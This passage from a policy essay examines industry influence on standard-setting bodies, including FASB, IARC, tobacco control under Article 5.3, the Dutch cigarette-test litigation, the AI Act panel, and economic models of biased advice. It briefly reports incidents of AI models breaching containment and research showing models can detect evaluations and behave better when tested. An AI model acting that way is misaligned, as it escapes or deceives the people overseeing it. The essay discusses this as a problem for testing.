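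Congress put pressure on FASB again during the financial crisis. On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chair that Congress would act if FASB didn't relax its rules on valuing assets that had stopped trading. FASB adopted changes three weeks later. The IASB had already yielded to EU pressure in October 2008, when it let banks reclassify some assets to avoid showing losses and skipped its usual public consultation.

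Excluding company employees from a board therefore doesn't stop companies from pressing for weaker standards, but it does make the pressure easier to see. The public record shows how each senator voted on options, whereas the EITI board never revealed who had objected to removing Exxon's representative. Winning a majority in Congress is also harder than withholding consent in a committee, so companies can fight this way only over rules that matter a great deal to them.

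### Whether old habits survive a resignation

A member who has sold her shares may still think like her former colleagues. Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna tested this in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (2013) by examining whether the backgrounds of FASB members and SEC commissioners predicted the kinds of standards FASB had proposed since 1973. They classified the proposals using comment letters from the largest audit firms, which often said in them whether a proposal would make accounts more or less reliable (verifiable by others) and more or less relevant (useful for investors' decisions).

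Allen and Ramanna found that when more of FASB's members had worked in financial services, its proposals tended to be more relevant and less reliable. This was partly because those members preferred fair value, which records an asset at its estimated current price instead of its original cost. Investors learn more from the current price, but when an asset rarely trades, that price depends on estimates that managers can skew. Proposals tended to show the opposite pattern when more members were affiliated with the Democratic Party, but only when the analysis left out financial background.

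These members had left their employers, so the result suggests that careers shape standards even without a continuing financial tie. It is weaker evidence that finance captured FASB. Commercial banks fought fair value in 2009, so the members' preference for it looks more like professional conviction than loyalty to the industry. The result is also limited because only a few dozen people had ever served on FASB, they decided together, and the trustees may have picked financiers because fair value was already gaining support. The measure came from the letters of audit firms, which had their own reasons to dislike numbers that are hard to verify, since investors can sue an auditor over them.

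Serving on a board may also weaken members' earlier loyalties. *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (2014) compares members chosen before and after 1985, when FASB finished the main part of its conceptual framework, the principles from which it derives individual standards. Observers at the time thought the framework only slightly favoured measuring profit through changes in assets and liabilities. According to the study, that preference then reinforced itself, and members chosen later voted less like the groups they came from. If so, full-time service can replace an industry's assumptions with a profession's, which gives some protection against industry influence but risks groupthink.

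Neither study considers how people may be influenced by the jobs they hope to get next. The PCAOB had a serious case of this among its staff. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, so it could review the work on those audits beforehand. Some of the information came from former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired, and some from a PCAOB employee who, according to the SEC, was seeking a job at KPMG. The firm admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A rule that only required people to cut past ties would not have prevented any of this. AI safety institutes face a similar risk because they recruit from companies and lose staff to them.

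### Scientific panels that bar conflicts without full-time jobs

Most scientific panels can't pay their members a full-time salary, so they can't ask a professor to give up her post. Instead, they generally try to choose people who have no relevant conflict of interest. It is harder to decide what to do about an expert who has a conflict but knows something nobody else does.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups to judge whether substances such as asbestos or processed meat can cause cancer. Under the 2019 preamble to its series of evaluations, working group members must have no real or apparent conflict of interest. A scientist with critical knowledge and a conflict can attend as an "invited specialist", who may answer questions and contribute text on matters such as how people come into contact with a substance.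 Invited specialists may not chair a meeting or subgroup, draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the evaluation.

Codex observers also speak without voting, but they can propose wording on any point. IARC keeps conflicted experts out of the most important drafting, which addresses the risk that a persuasive first draft will decide the outcome before anyone votes.

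IARC's 2015 evaluation of the weedkiller glyphosate showed that the rule covers campaigners as well as companies. The statistician Christopher Portier attended as an invited specialist because he worked part-time for an environmental group. The working group classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and Portier later advised law firms suing its manufacturer, Monsanto. Critics said these ties tainted the result. IARC could reply that he had no part in the evaluation. Its rules were a weaker defence of the choice of topic, since Portier had chaired the advisory group that recommended glyphosate for review in 2014. Outsiders also cannot check how much a respected specialist sways colleagues in a closed meeting.

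The EU AI Act's Scientific Panel has a stricter entry rule but a looser definition of independence. Article 68 requires its experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, to take instructions from no one, and to publish a declaration of interests. The independence requirement excludes a developer's current employees, but the Act does not say how large a research grant from a developer would end a professor's independence, or how long a former employee must have been away. The Commission, which chooses the experts, makes those judgements.

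The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and can issue formal alerts about systemic risks, but it does not write standards. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, by late November 2026 the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had breached containment. If experts on either company's payroll had drafted those questions, their involvement would have been hard to defend, whatever they had asked.

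The United Nations requires members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, but the resolution that established the panel does not bar people with ties to AI companies. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to publish an annual summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff are ineligible. The General Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. They include the journalist Maria Ressa and the engineer Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business.

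A weaker rule is easier to accept here because the panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy and are not binding. The limit on affiliations also prevents any one company from supplying more than two members, though twenty companies could still supply one each.

### The Siemens chair as the EU's AI envoy

In the same month that the Commission appointed the Scientific Panel, it named a serving company chair, Jim Hagemann Snabe of Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. He advises the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on how to increase the use of AI in European industry. The appointment came weeks after Siemens had helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*).

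Kim van Sparrentak, who led the Greens' work on AI in the European Parliament, told Haeck that Siemens had "fought hard against AI rules" and would now help decide how Europe adopts the technology. Centre-left members of the Parliament also questioned the choice, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). Domani's *Il chair Siemens promosso inviato Ue sull'Ia* reports that one of them, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, called the appointment a conflict of interest and said von der Leyen should answer for it.

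Snabe's appointment is partly defensible because his task is to promote the use of AI, and he has no vote on any rule. As a former head of the software company SAP who now chairs Siemens, a large manufacturer, he probably understands better than most officials why factories are slow to adopt AI. But companies blame regulation, among other things, for slow adoption, so advice on adoption easily becomes advice on regulation. Siemens also sells industrial AI, and as its chair he has a duty to look after its interests. He would almost certainly have failed the independence test for the Scientific Panel.

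Snabe was still chairing Siemens in September, when Gonçalves (2026) reported in *Da administração da Siemens para Bruxelas?* that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had opened an inquiry after four civil society organisations complained. The Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) lists the Commission's rules on special advisers among the subjects of the case, and classifies the complaint under both conflicts of interest and lack of transparency. The Ombudsman can find fault with the appointment and recommend changes, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

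## The case for exclusion: tobacco control

Under the guidelines for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, governments should never include a cigarette company's employees in their delegations. Codex, by contrast, allows governments to include food company employees and have them speak for the country. Supporters of exclusion believe that cigarette makers want the treaty to fail, so they would give the companies no vote or advisory role and have officials meet with them as little as possible.

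### Article 5.3 and its guidelines

In 2003, governments concluded the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which covers taxes, advertising, packaging and smoke-free places, among other things. Article 5.3 requires member countries to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", within the limits of their own law. It contains no details on how to do this, so in 2008 the member countries unanimously adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*.

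The guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health policy. Most conflict-of-interest rules concern a person's circumstances, which the person can declare or change. The tobacco industry's conflict comes from its product, so a cigarette company cannot resolve it through disclosure.

The practical advice is therefore that nobody who works for the industry, or for an organisation furthering its interests, should belong to a government committee or advisory group that sets or carries out tobacco or public health policy. Governments should not send such people to the treaty's conferences either, even if the state owns the tobacco company. Officials should meet the industry only when "strictly necessary" to regulate it, in public where possible, and should disclose records of the meetings. They should refuse partnerships with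 the industry, voluntary codes offered in place of law, and draft legislation that the industry helped to write.

Governments can still use what companies know. Under the guidelines, they should require companies to report regularly on production, market share, marketing and lobbying, and punish those that supply false information. Companies then have a legal duty to answer the government's questions, rather than choosing what to reveal in a meeting. The guidelines do not ban former employees, but applicants for relevant public posts should have to declare past work for the industry. A retired cigarette engineer could therefore advise a health ministry, much as a retired auditor can join an accounting board.

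### The argument for exclusion and the industry's objections

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended. By WHO's estimate, tobacco kills up to half of the users who do not quit. A committee cannot agree on a safe cigarette as it might agree on a safe battery.
2. The industry has a record of deception. In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the main American companies had conspired for decades to mislead the public about smoking, including by marketing "light" cigarettes as less harmful.
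3. Regulators can get the knowledge they need elsewhere. A public laboratory can buy cigarettes in a shop and test them, and epidemiologists do not need a company's permission to study smokers.

Exclusion depends on four conditions, and tobacco control meets all of them. The product cannot be made safe, so companies and health officials have nothing to negotiate. Officials could use the companies' advice despite their interest if the companies had been honest, but they were not. People outside the industry also understand the product, so regulators can do without the companies' knowledge. Finally, the government can force companies to comply. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), by contrast, could hardly exclude oil companies, because it wants them to disclose information voluntarily.

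Tobacco companies object that they are lawful businesses with a right to be heard on rules that affect their property and staff. Written consultations and public hearings largely meet this objection, and the guidelines allow both. Companies also say they have information governments need, for instance about smuggling. Such information justifies some contact with customs officials, but not a seat on a committee that writes health warnings.

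A better objection is that the first premise is out of date, because the same companies now sell vapes and heated tobacco, which may do less harm than cigarettes. Derek Yach, who had led WHO's work on tobacco while governments were negotiating the treaty, came to believe that the industry could help smokers switch. In 2017 he launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World with a pledge of about $80 million a year from Philip Morris International. WHO refused to work with the foundation and told governments to do the same. If companies did replace cigarettes with these products, their interests might partly overlap with public health. But Philip Morris International still sells hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year, and it has good reason to exaggerate how safe the alternatives are.

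### Two ways for a machine to smoke a cigarette

Cigarette testing is the closest thing to a natural experiment on exclusion. A committee full of industry staff and a network of public laboratories have each adopted a method for measuring cigarette smoke. In both methods, a machine puffs on a cigarette and a laboratory measures the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in the smoke.

| Setting | ISO method | WHO Intense method |
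|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Puff duration | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Time from one puff to the next | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Ventilation holes in the filter | Open | Blocked |

Filter holes matter most for "light" brands. When a smoking machine draws on the cigarette, fresh air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. Smokers tend to cover the holes with their fingers or lips, so they get less air and more smoke.

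ISO (2014) compared the two sets of settings using L&M One, a cigarette with an official tar yield of 1 mg and a filter ventilation of 76%. Under the ISO settings, the machine takes one 35 ml puff a minute, and about 76% of it is air from the holes, so only 8.4 ml comes through the burning tobacco. Under the intense settings, it takes two 55 ml puffs a minute, and all 110 ml comes through the tobacco, 13 times as much. For a cigarette without holes, the intense settings draw only about three times as much. This difference is why the results for light brands change most, although tar does not rise in exact proportion, partly because harder puffing burns the cigarette down sooner.

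### The industry's part in the ISO method

ISO's tobacco committee is made up of national standards institutes, which can send company staff. Much of the committee's technical work came from CORESTA, a research association that tobacco companies dominate. Lawsuits in the United States later made company documents public. Shatenstein's *Smoke in the machine* quotes a 1993 letter from Philip Morris Europe that describes CORESTA as "100% controlled by the industry" and the ISO committee as about 80% industry. The letter recommended doing all the technical work inside CORESTA and then getting ISO to endorse it.

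Richard Baker, a scientist at British American Tobacco (BAT), answered the critics who had publicised these documents. Baker's *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, first published in 2002, points out that a US government agency, the Federal Trade Commission, specified the first machine standard in 1966. CORESTA published a similar method in 1969, and ISO harmonised the national versions in 1991. Baker maintained that the purpose was always to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, and that nobody expected the results to predict what a smoker takes in. He also said that tobacco companies made up 44% of the ISO committee. Shatenstein replied that nearly all the other members came from the industry's partners and suppliers.

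Companies gained from changing the basic test method, although Baker is right that the industry did not invent it. The EU had decided to limit tar to 15 mg per cigarette, and the Marlboro sold there measured about 15.5 mg. Philip Morris led a three-year effort to harmonise the test methods, and under the new ISO method the cigarette measured about 14.5 mg. A manager who described this in a 1993 memo noted that the product had not changed. The memo is better evidence of intent than is usually available for Carpenter and Moss's test, although the 1 mg difference is small compared with the effect of the ventilation holes.

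Competition between companies did little to correct the method. In the 1980s BAT sold a cigarette called Barclay, whose filter had air channels that smokers' lips partly blocked. The machine measured 1 mg of tar from it, but about 5 mg when the channels were blocked. Philip Morris complained, and the two companies argued at ISO meetings for years. BAT replied that smokers get more tar from every ventilated cigarette than the machine measures. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new test for Barclay's type of filter, and Philip Morris dropped its litigation. The test for ordinary ventilated cigarettes, which both companies sold, stayed the same.

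The WHO method, by contrast, began with Canadian health authorities, who devised its more intense settings to get more realistic figures. According to Tobacco in Australia's *Measuring emissions and exposure to tobacco products*, a WHO study group recommended these settings in 2004 because they came close to the most that an ordinary smoker could be expected to inhale. WHO's Tobacco Laboratory Network, made up of government, university and independent laboratories, then developed them into an official method.

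### What the Dutch tests found

In 2018 RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tested 100 cigarette brands with the Canadian settings. Tar was 2 to 26 times higher than manufacturers had reported under the ISO method, nicotine 2 to 17 times higher and carbon monoxide 2 to 20 times higher. All but one of the brands exceeded the EU's limits of 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide per cigarette, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018).

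RIVM later used the WHO method on all filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands. *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) reports that every brand exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide, and only three met the nicotine limit. Marlboro Red had 28 mg of tar instead of the reported 10 mg, and Marlboro Prime had 17 mg instead of 1 mg. A Prime has a tenth of the tar in a Red by the official figures, but about 60% by the WHO method.

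The companies had not broken the law, because the EU wrote its limits for the ISO method. Applying the same limits to a more intense test makes the standard much stricter. If a regulator adopted the WHO method but raised the tar limit to 30 mg, nearly every brand would pass again. A standard's strictness therefore depends on both the test and the limit, and someone who controls either can weaken it.

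### Eight years in court

In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other organisations asked the country's product safety authority, the NVWA, to remove from the market cigarettes that failed the more intense test. Their request, TabakNee's *HANDHAVINGSVERZOEK inzake SJOEMELSIGARET*, called the industry's role in the official method the "ultimate breach" of Article 5.3. The NVWA refused, and a court in Rotterdam asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the law prescribing the ISO method was valid.

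The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the law in February 2022. It held in *Filter cigarettes* (2022) that Article 5.3 "does not prohibit all participation" by the industry in setting tobacco rules, but aims to stop the industry's interests from influencing policy. Companies had helped to write the ISO standards, but that did not by itself make the EU law invalid. The Court also declined to consider studies of the test that postdated the 2014 law.

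But the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, so the Court held that they bound manufacturers but not the general public. The Rotterdam court relied on this ruling when it found that the ISO method did not reflect how people smoke and ordered the NVWA to act. Philip Morris, BAT and other manufacturers appealed, as did the NVWA and the Dutch health ministry. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026) lists the two public bodies alongside the companies.

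The second judgment requires that the public have free access to standards that EU law makes mandatory to protect health, and that the EU bear the cost, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). But the foundation had been able to read the ISO standards, so it could no longer insist on another method. The Dutch appeal court annulled the order to the NVWA on 13 October 2026, and its decision is final, according to Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten*.

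According to the foundation's own website, the NVWA and the health ministry both agree in principle that the ISO method is inadequate (TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026)), but they defended it in court because the law prescribes it. The European Commission can update the method (the National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026)), and the foundation now wants it changed when the EU revises its tobacco law.

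### What the comparison proves

The episode shows how much can depend on a technical standard, since nearly every cigarette in Dutch shops is legal under one test and illegal under the other, at the same limits. It also shows that such a standard is hard to change once it is part of the law, even when the regulators who enforce it no longer trust it.

The comparison between the ISO and Canadian methods is weaker evidence that excluding companies leads to better standards, because the methods differed in many other ways. The ISO method descends from one that a government agency devised in the 1960s, when researchers knew less about how smokers adapt to weaker cigarettes. Its stated purpose was to rank products, whereas Canada wanted figures closer to what smokers take in. It was EU lawmakers who based health limits on the ISO method, despite warnings from health groups.

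The ISO committee eventually produced its own intense method. According to ISO, 20 of the committee's 26 members voted in 2007 to set up a working group, invite WHO's experts and wait for WHO's proposal before drafting. The group's trial involved 35 participants, more than half of them tobacco companies. The resulting standard, *Cigarettes — Routine analytical cigarette smoking machine* (2018), cites demand from several countries and from the tobacco treaty's conferences. So a committee full of industry staff adopted a tougher test, but only after governments had asked for it and 14 years after the WHO study group's recommendation. Companies also had little to lose by accepting it, since EU law still prescribed the old test.

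Some public-health researchers also doubt that the intense method is more accurate. Hammond, Wiebel and colleagues (2007), in *Revising the machine smoking regime for cigarette emissions*, compared data on 238 Canadian brands under both sets of settings, reviewed the alternatives, and concluded that none, including the Canadian settings, represented smokers or predicted their exposure better than the ISO method. A machine with fixed settings cannot reproduce the way people adjust their smoking to get the nicotine they want. The group included the director of the British campaign Action on Smoking and Health, so this is not an industry argument. RIVM still considers the WHO method closer to real smoking, and the method does remove the advantage that companies gain by adding holes. But even a body that excludes companies can choose a stricter test that still measures harm poorly.

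### Whether governments follow Article 5.3

Many governments have adopted rules based on Article 5.3 without changing much about how their officials work. *Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) draws on 115 interviews with officials, campaigners and others in Ethiopia, India and Uganda, three countries with such rules. Health officials knew the rules and mostly supported them. Officials in trade, finance and agriculture often did not know the rules existed. One official in the Indian state of Karnataka remembered a notice about avoiding the industry but not what was in it.

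Some officials who understood the issue still preferred to work with the companies. An Ethiopian revenue and customs official said that "interactions don't lead to interference", and a Ugandan trade official accepted that there was a conflict of interest but said the ministry had to support the economy. The rules also lacked practical tools. Of the three countries, only India had formal guidelines on which contacts count as necessary or a code of conduct to prevent conflicts of interest. Ralston and colleagues expected the commitments to have limited effect on how governments consult the industry. Their evidence comes from interviews, not records of meetings, so it may miss secret contacts and unreported compliance.

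Richer governments have similar gaps. In December 2023 the European Ombudsman found maladministration at the European Commission because the Commission had not ensured that all its departments were open about their meetings with tobacco lobbyists.

It is harder to say whether Article 5.3 makes tobacco policy stricter. Countries that join the treaty also commit to advertising bans, health warnings and other measures, so researchers cannot credit a fall in smoking to the rule on industry contact. Governments that already want strict tobacco laws are also more likely to restrict lobbying. A good test would compare similar ministries in the same country before and after only some of them limited meetings with the industry.

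### Whether AI companies resemble tobacco companies

Several people have compared the AI and tobacco industries. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argue that big technology companies fund academic research much as tobacco companies did, to improve their image and influence what scientists study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* likens calls to delay AI rules until there is more evidence to the tobacco industry's old tactics. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told CBS in November 2025 that AI companies could end up like cigarette or opioid makers if they knew of dangers and kept quiet. These are arguments for independent research, earlier regulation and candour. They do not by themselves justify barring AI companies from standards bodies, which depends on whether the conditions for exclusion hold.

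AI mostly fails the first test. People use AI models to write software and translate documents without any harm comparable to that of smoking, and a standard can aim to make the models safer. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI companies and sits on Amazon's board, compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and would regulate the uses instead of the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. If they are right, the conflict over that product is at least as irreconcilable as the one over tobacco. But they want governments to stop companies from building it, which would leave no product standard to negotiate. For the models that companies sell today, the conflict is more ordinary, because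 testing costs money and delays releases.

AI companies' record on honesty is mixed. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU AI Act while its chief executive publicly called for regulation. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and the company then said it would not enforce them. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies publish some unflattering test results. Cigarette companies, by contrast, spent decades publicly denying what their own scientists had told them. Outsiders know this mainly because courts forced those companies to release their files, so the lack of a similar record for AI companies may partly reflect how young the industry is.

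The comparison is weakest on the third condition, knowledge from elsewhere. RIVM could buy every brand of filter cigarette on the Dutch market. A public laboratory can pay to use a commercial AI model, but it usually cannot examine the model's inner workings or training data, and it may not know about models that a company uses only internally. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that auditors who can only put questions to a model will miss problems they could find with deeper access. This is a reason to make companies provide access, which the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand for general-purpose models, but not necessarily to give them a vote. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Their recommendations centre on building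 technical expertise in government and civil society, funding it independently and making lobbying more transparent, rather than on banning contact with companies.

Many AI standards are also voluntary, so a body that excluded companies might write rules that nobody followed. A ban on anyone furthering the industry's interests would also be hard to apply in a field where so many academics have taken companies' money.

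The smoke tests support a narrower restriction, which is to keep companies from choosing the tests for their own products. Machine readings for ventilated cigarettes were lower than what smokers actually inhaled, and the companies that sold them had little reason to fix this. AI has a similar problem, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, though less reliably than people could. A standards body could take data and comments from developers on this problem and still leave the choice of test and pass mark to people who do not work for the developers.

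## How much a biased party's advice is worth

Codex hears from food companies and leaves the decision to governments, while under the tobacco treaty's guidelines, governments should get their knowledge elsewhere. The choice between these approaches depends partly on how much a company will reveal when it has a stake in the decision. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, mostly with a model simple enough to solve by hand.

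### One engineer and one temperature limit

Suppose a committee writing a fire-safety standard for home batteries must set the maximum temperature at which a battery may keep charging. The right limit, which balances fires against costs, lies between 40 and 60 °C, and the committee considers every value in that range equally likely. Only a manufacturer's engineer knows the right figure. Because cooling is expensive, she wants the limit set a few degrees above that figure, whatever it is.

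Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this kind of problem. In their simplest version, the right limit lies between 0 (here 40 °C, the strictest) and 1 (60 °C, the laxest), so one degree is 0.05. The engineer wants the limit to be higher than the right one by a bias b. The committee's loss is the squared distance between the limit it sets and the right one, so an error of four degrees counts sixteen times as much as an error of one. The engineer's loss is the squared distance between the limit the committee sets and the one she would prefer. She can say anything without penalty, nobody can check it, and the committee knows her bias.

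If the committee ignores her, it does best to choose the midpoint, 50 °C, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Asking her for the exact figure doesn't work. If her bias is four degrees and the committee believes her, she will add four. If it subtracts four from whatever she says, she will add eight. But she can credibly give a vague answer. Suppose she may say only "42 or below" or "above 42", and the committee responds with the middle of the range, which is 41 or 51 °C. If she knows the right limit is exactly 42, she would like 46, which is equally far from both. She prefers 41 if the right limit is lower and 51 if it is higher, so she has no reason to lie and the committee can believe her.

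The engineer can report more precisely when the bias is smaller. For the engineer to be honest at every boundary, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

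### Listening, delegating and setting a ceiling

The committee can also let the engineer set the limit, but she will always set it too high by b, at a loss of b². Or it can let her choose any limit up to a ceiling of 1 − b. She gets the limit she wants when the right standard is below 1 − 2b, and she chooses the ceiling when it is higher. When she chooses the ceiling, the committee learns only that the right standard lies between 1 − 2b and 1. The ceiling is the midpoint of that range, which is the limit the committee would choose with only that information. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no binding rule does better than this ceiling in this model, including rules that pick some limits at random.

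| What the committee does | Expected loss | b = 0.05 (1 °C) | b = 0.2 (4 °C) | b = 0.3 (6 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the engineer | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Listens, then decides | 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 | 0.016 (N = 3) | 0.061 (N = 2) | 0.083 (N = 1) |
| Lets her decide | b² | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Lets her decide up to a ceiling of 1 − b | b² − 4b³/3, for b up to 0.5 | 0.0023 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

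The square root of the loss gives a typical error in degrees. With a bias of four degrees, the typical error is 5.8 degrees if the committee ignores her, 4.9 if it listens to her, 4.0 if it lets her decide, and 3.4 if it lets her decide but imposes the ceiling.

Advice alone is worthless once b reaches 0.25, or five degrees. If an engineer with that much bias knew that the right limit was 40 °C, she would want at least 45, so the committee's uninformed choice of 50 would suit her at least as well as the truth. This cut-off assumes that she speaks only once. Goltsman and colleagues note that she can convey some information at biases up to about 0.35 through several rounds of talk, and up to 0.5 through a neutral mediator. At b = 0.3, the best mediator reduces the loss to 0.07, which is still worse than the ceiling.

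Because the mediator has to make some recommendations at random, the committee's decision depends less on what the engineer says, and she gains less by exaggerating. An unreliable channel can have the same effect. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example with b = 0.1 in which replacing one in every 126 messages with a random one reduces the committee's loss slightly, from 37/1200 to 36/1200. A standards body is unlikely to adopt either device, but they show that the value of advice depends on the procedure as well as on the adviser.

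In the table, letting the biased engineer decide beats listening to her at biases of both 0.05 and 0.2. When the committee keeps the decision, she hides detail to protect herself from its corrections, and losing that detail harms the decision more than her bias would. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that delegation is better unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, full delegation is worse than ignoring the engineer when her bias is above about 0.29, the point where b² exceeds 1/12.

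Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the expert's choice usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An expert who expects a veto proposes what will pass, which may not reflect what she knows. A regulator is in a similar position when it lets an industry committee draft a standard and only decides whether to accept it.

According to Dessein, the best choice is sometimes to hand the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the engineer's bias is 0.3 and the committee leaves the limit to a retired engineer with half that bias, who no longer knows the right figure. His aims are closer to hers than the committee's are, so she can credibly tell him which of two ranges the figure lies in, although she could tell the committee nothing credible. He will set the limit somewhat too high, but the committee's expected loss still falls from 0.083 to 0.066. This supports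 the accounting boards' practice of recruiting former auditors, even if they keep some sympathy for their old profession.

### A public minimum with discretion above it

A limit on how lax a standard may be is a minimum level of strictness, so the last row of the table supports having a public body set the minimum and letting companies choose any standard at least as strict. The public body doesn't have to extract a company's knowledge, because the company uses that knowledge when it chooses. The minimum prevents the worst errors, and industry input stays useful up to a bias of 0.5, twice the level at which advice alone becomes worthless.

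The minimum should be stricter for a more biased industry. In the battery example, the highest permitted limit is 59 °C for a bias of one degree, 56 °C for four and 54 °C for six. The company ends up at that limit 10%, 40% and 60% of the time, respectively. At b = 0.5 it always does, so the committee has in effect set the limit itself.

The result holds well beyond this example. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace it from a 1977 paper by Bengt Holmström through decades of work that dropped his assumptions about how likely each state of the world is and how harmful errors are. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal Delegation* (2008) applies the theory to regulating a monopolist that knows its own costs better than the regulator does, and finds that a single permitted range is best when the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

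The assumption most likely to fail is that the company's preferred standard gets stricter when the right standard does. The engineer wants a stricter limit when batteries are more dangerous, though still not one that is strict enough. A company that wanted the laxest limit whatever the facts would choose the minimum every time, so giving it discretion or asking its advice would be useless. Most companies probably fall somewhere between these two. A battery maker wants to avoid frequent fires because it fears recalls and lawsuits, but it may care much less about pollution from a mine that supplies it. Discretion above a minimum therefore makes more sense for harms that also hurt the company. According to work by Melumad and Shibano that Ball and Gao describe, the best rule may permit only two options if the bias itself varies strongly with the facts.

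The committee must also keep its promise. Once the engineer has chosen 52 °C under a rule that allows anything up to 56, the committee can work out that the right limit is 48 and will be tempted to impose it. If she expects that, she will choose a higher figure, and the committee must again interpret biased advice. A law that is hard to amend makes the promise credible, but it also preserves mistakes, as the EU's cigarette test showed. A reputation built over many decisions can also make the promise credible. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) studied a principal who faces a series of short-lived agents and found that, for small biases, letting the agent decide up to a threshold is almost always the best arrangement.

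Finally, the minimum has to be specific enough to exclude something. The AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy leaves a standards committee nearly as much freedom as no minimum at all. Codex's minimum for protein in formula is a better example, because any product below it needs an official evaluation.

### Two experts with opposed biases

In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second adds nothing. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. A longer debate that allows rebuttal may then bring out the whole truth, since an expert who exaggerates may give her opponent something to rebut.

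This result is the formal support for boards that pair companies with campaign groups, and it counts against relying on rival companies to correct each other when they all want a laxer limit. Both conclusions assume that the experts know everything relevant. In practice, two battery makers may have data on different chemistries, so hearing both can be worthwhile. But a campaign group often knows less than the company it opposes and has to guess, which makes it easy to mislead.

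Someone with the opposite bias may be useful even without independent knowledge. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister receives a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the junior's reports in a way that allows more honest reporting. For some levels of bias, the minister does better this way than by delegating, which reverses Dessein's ranking. A committee secretary known to favour strict limits might have the same effect on a company's submissions.

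Having more advisers can also hurt a decision-maker who does not know which ones are biased. In a model by Mark Thordal-Le Quement, consultation is costly and the decision-maker stops consulting experts once satisfied. Biased experts therefore imitate unbiased ones to discourage further consultation. Having more experts available, more trustworthy ones, or cheaper consultation can leave the decision-maker worse off.

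### Claims that someone can check

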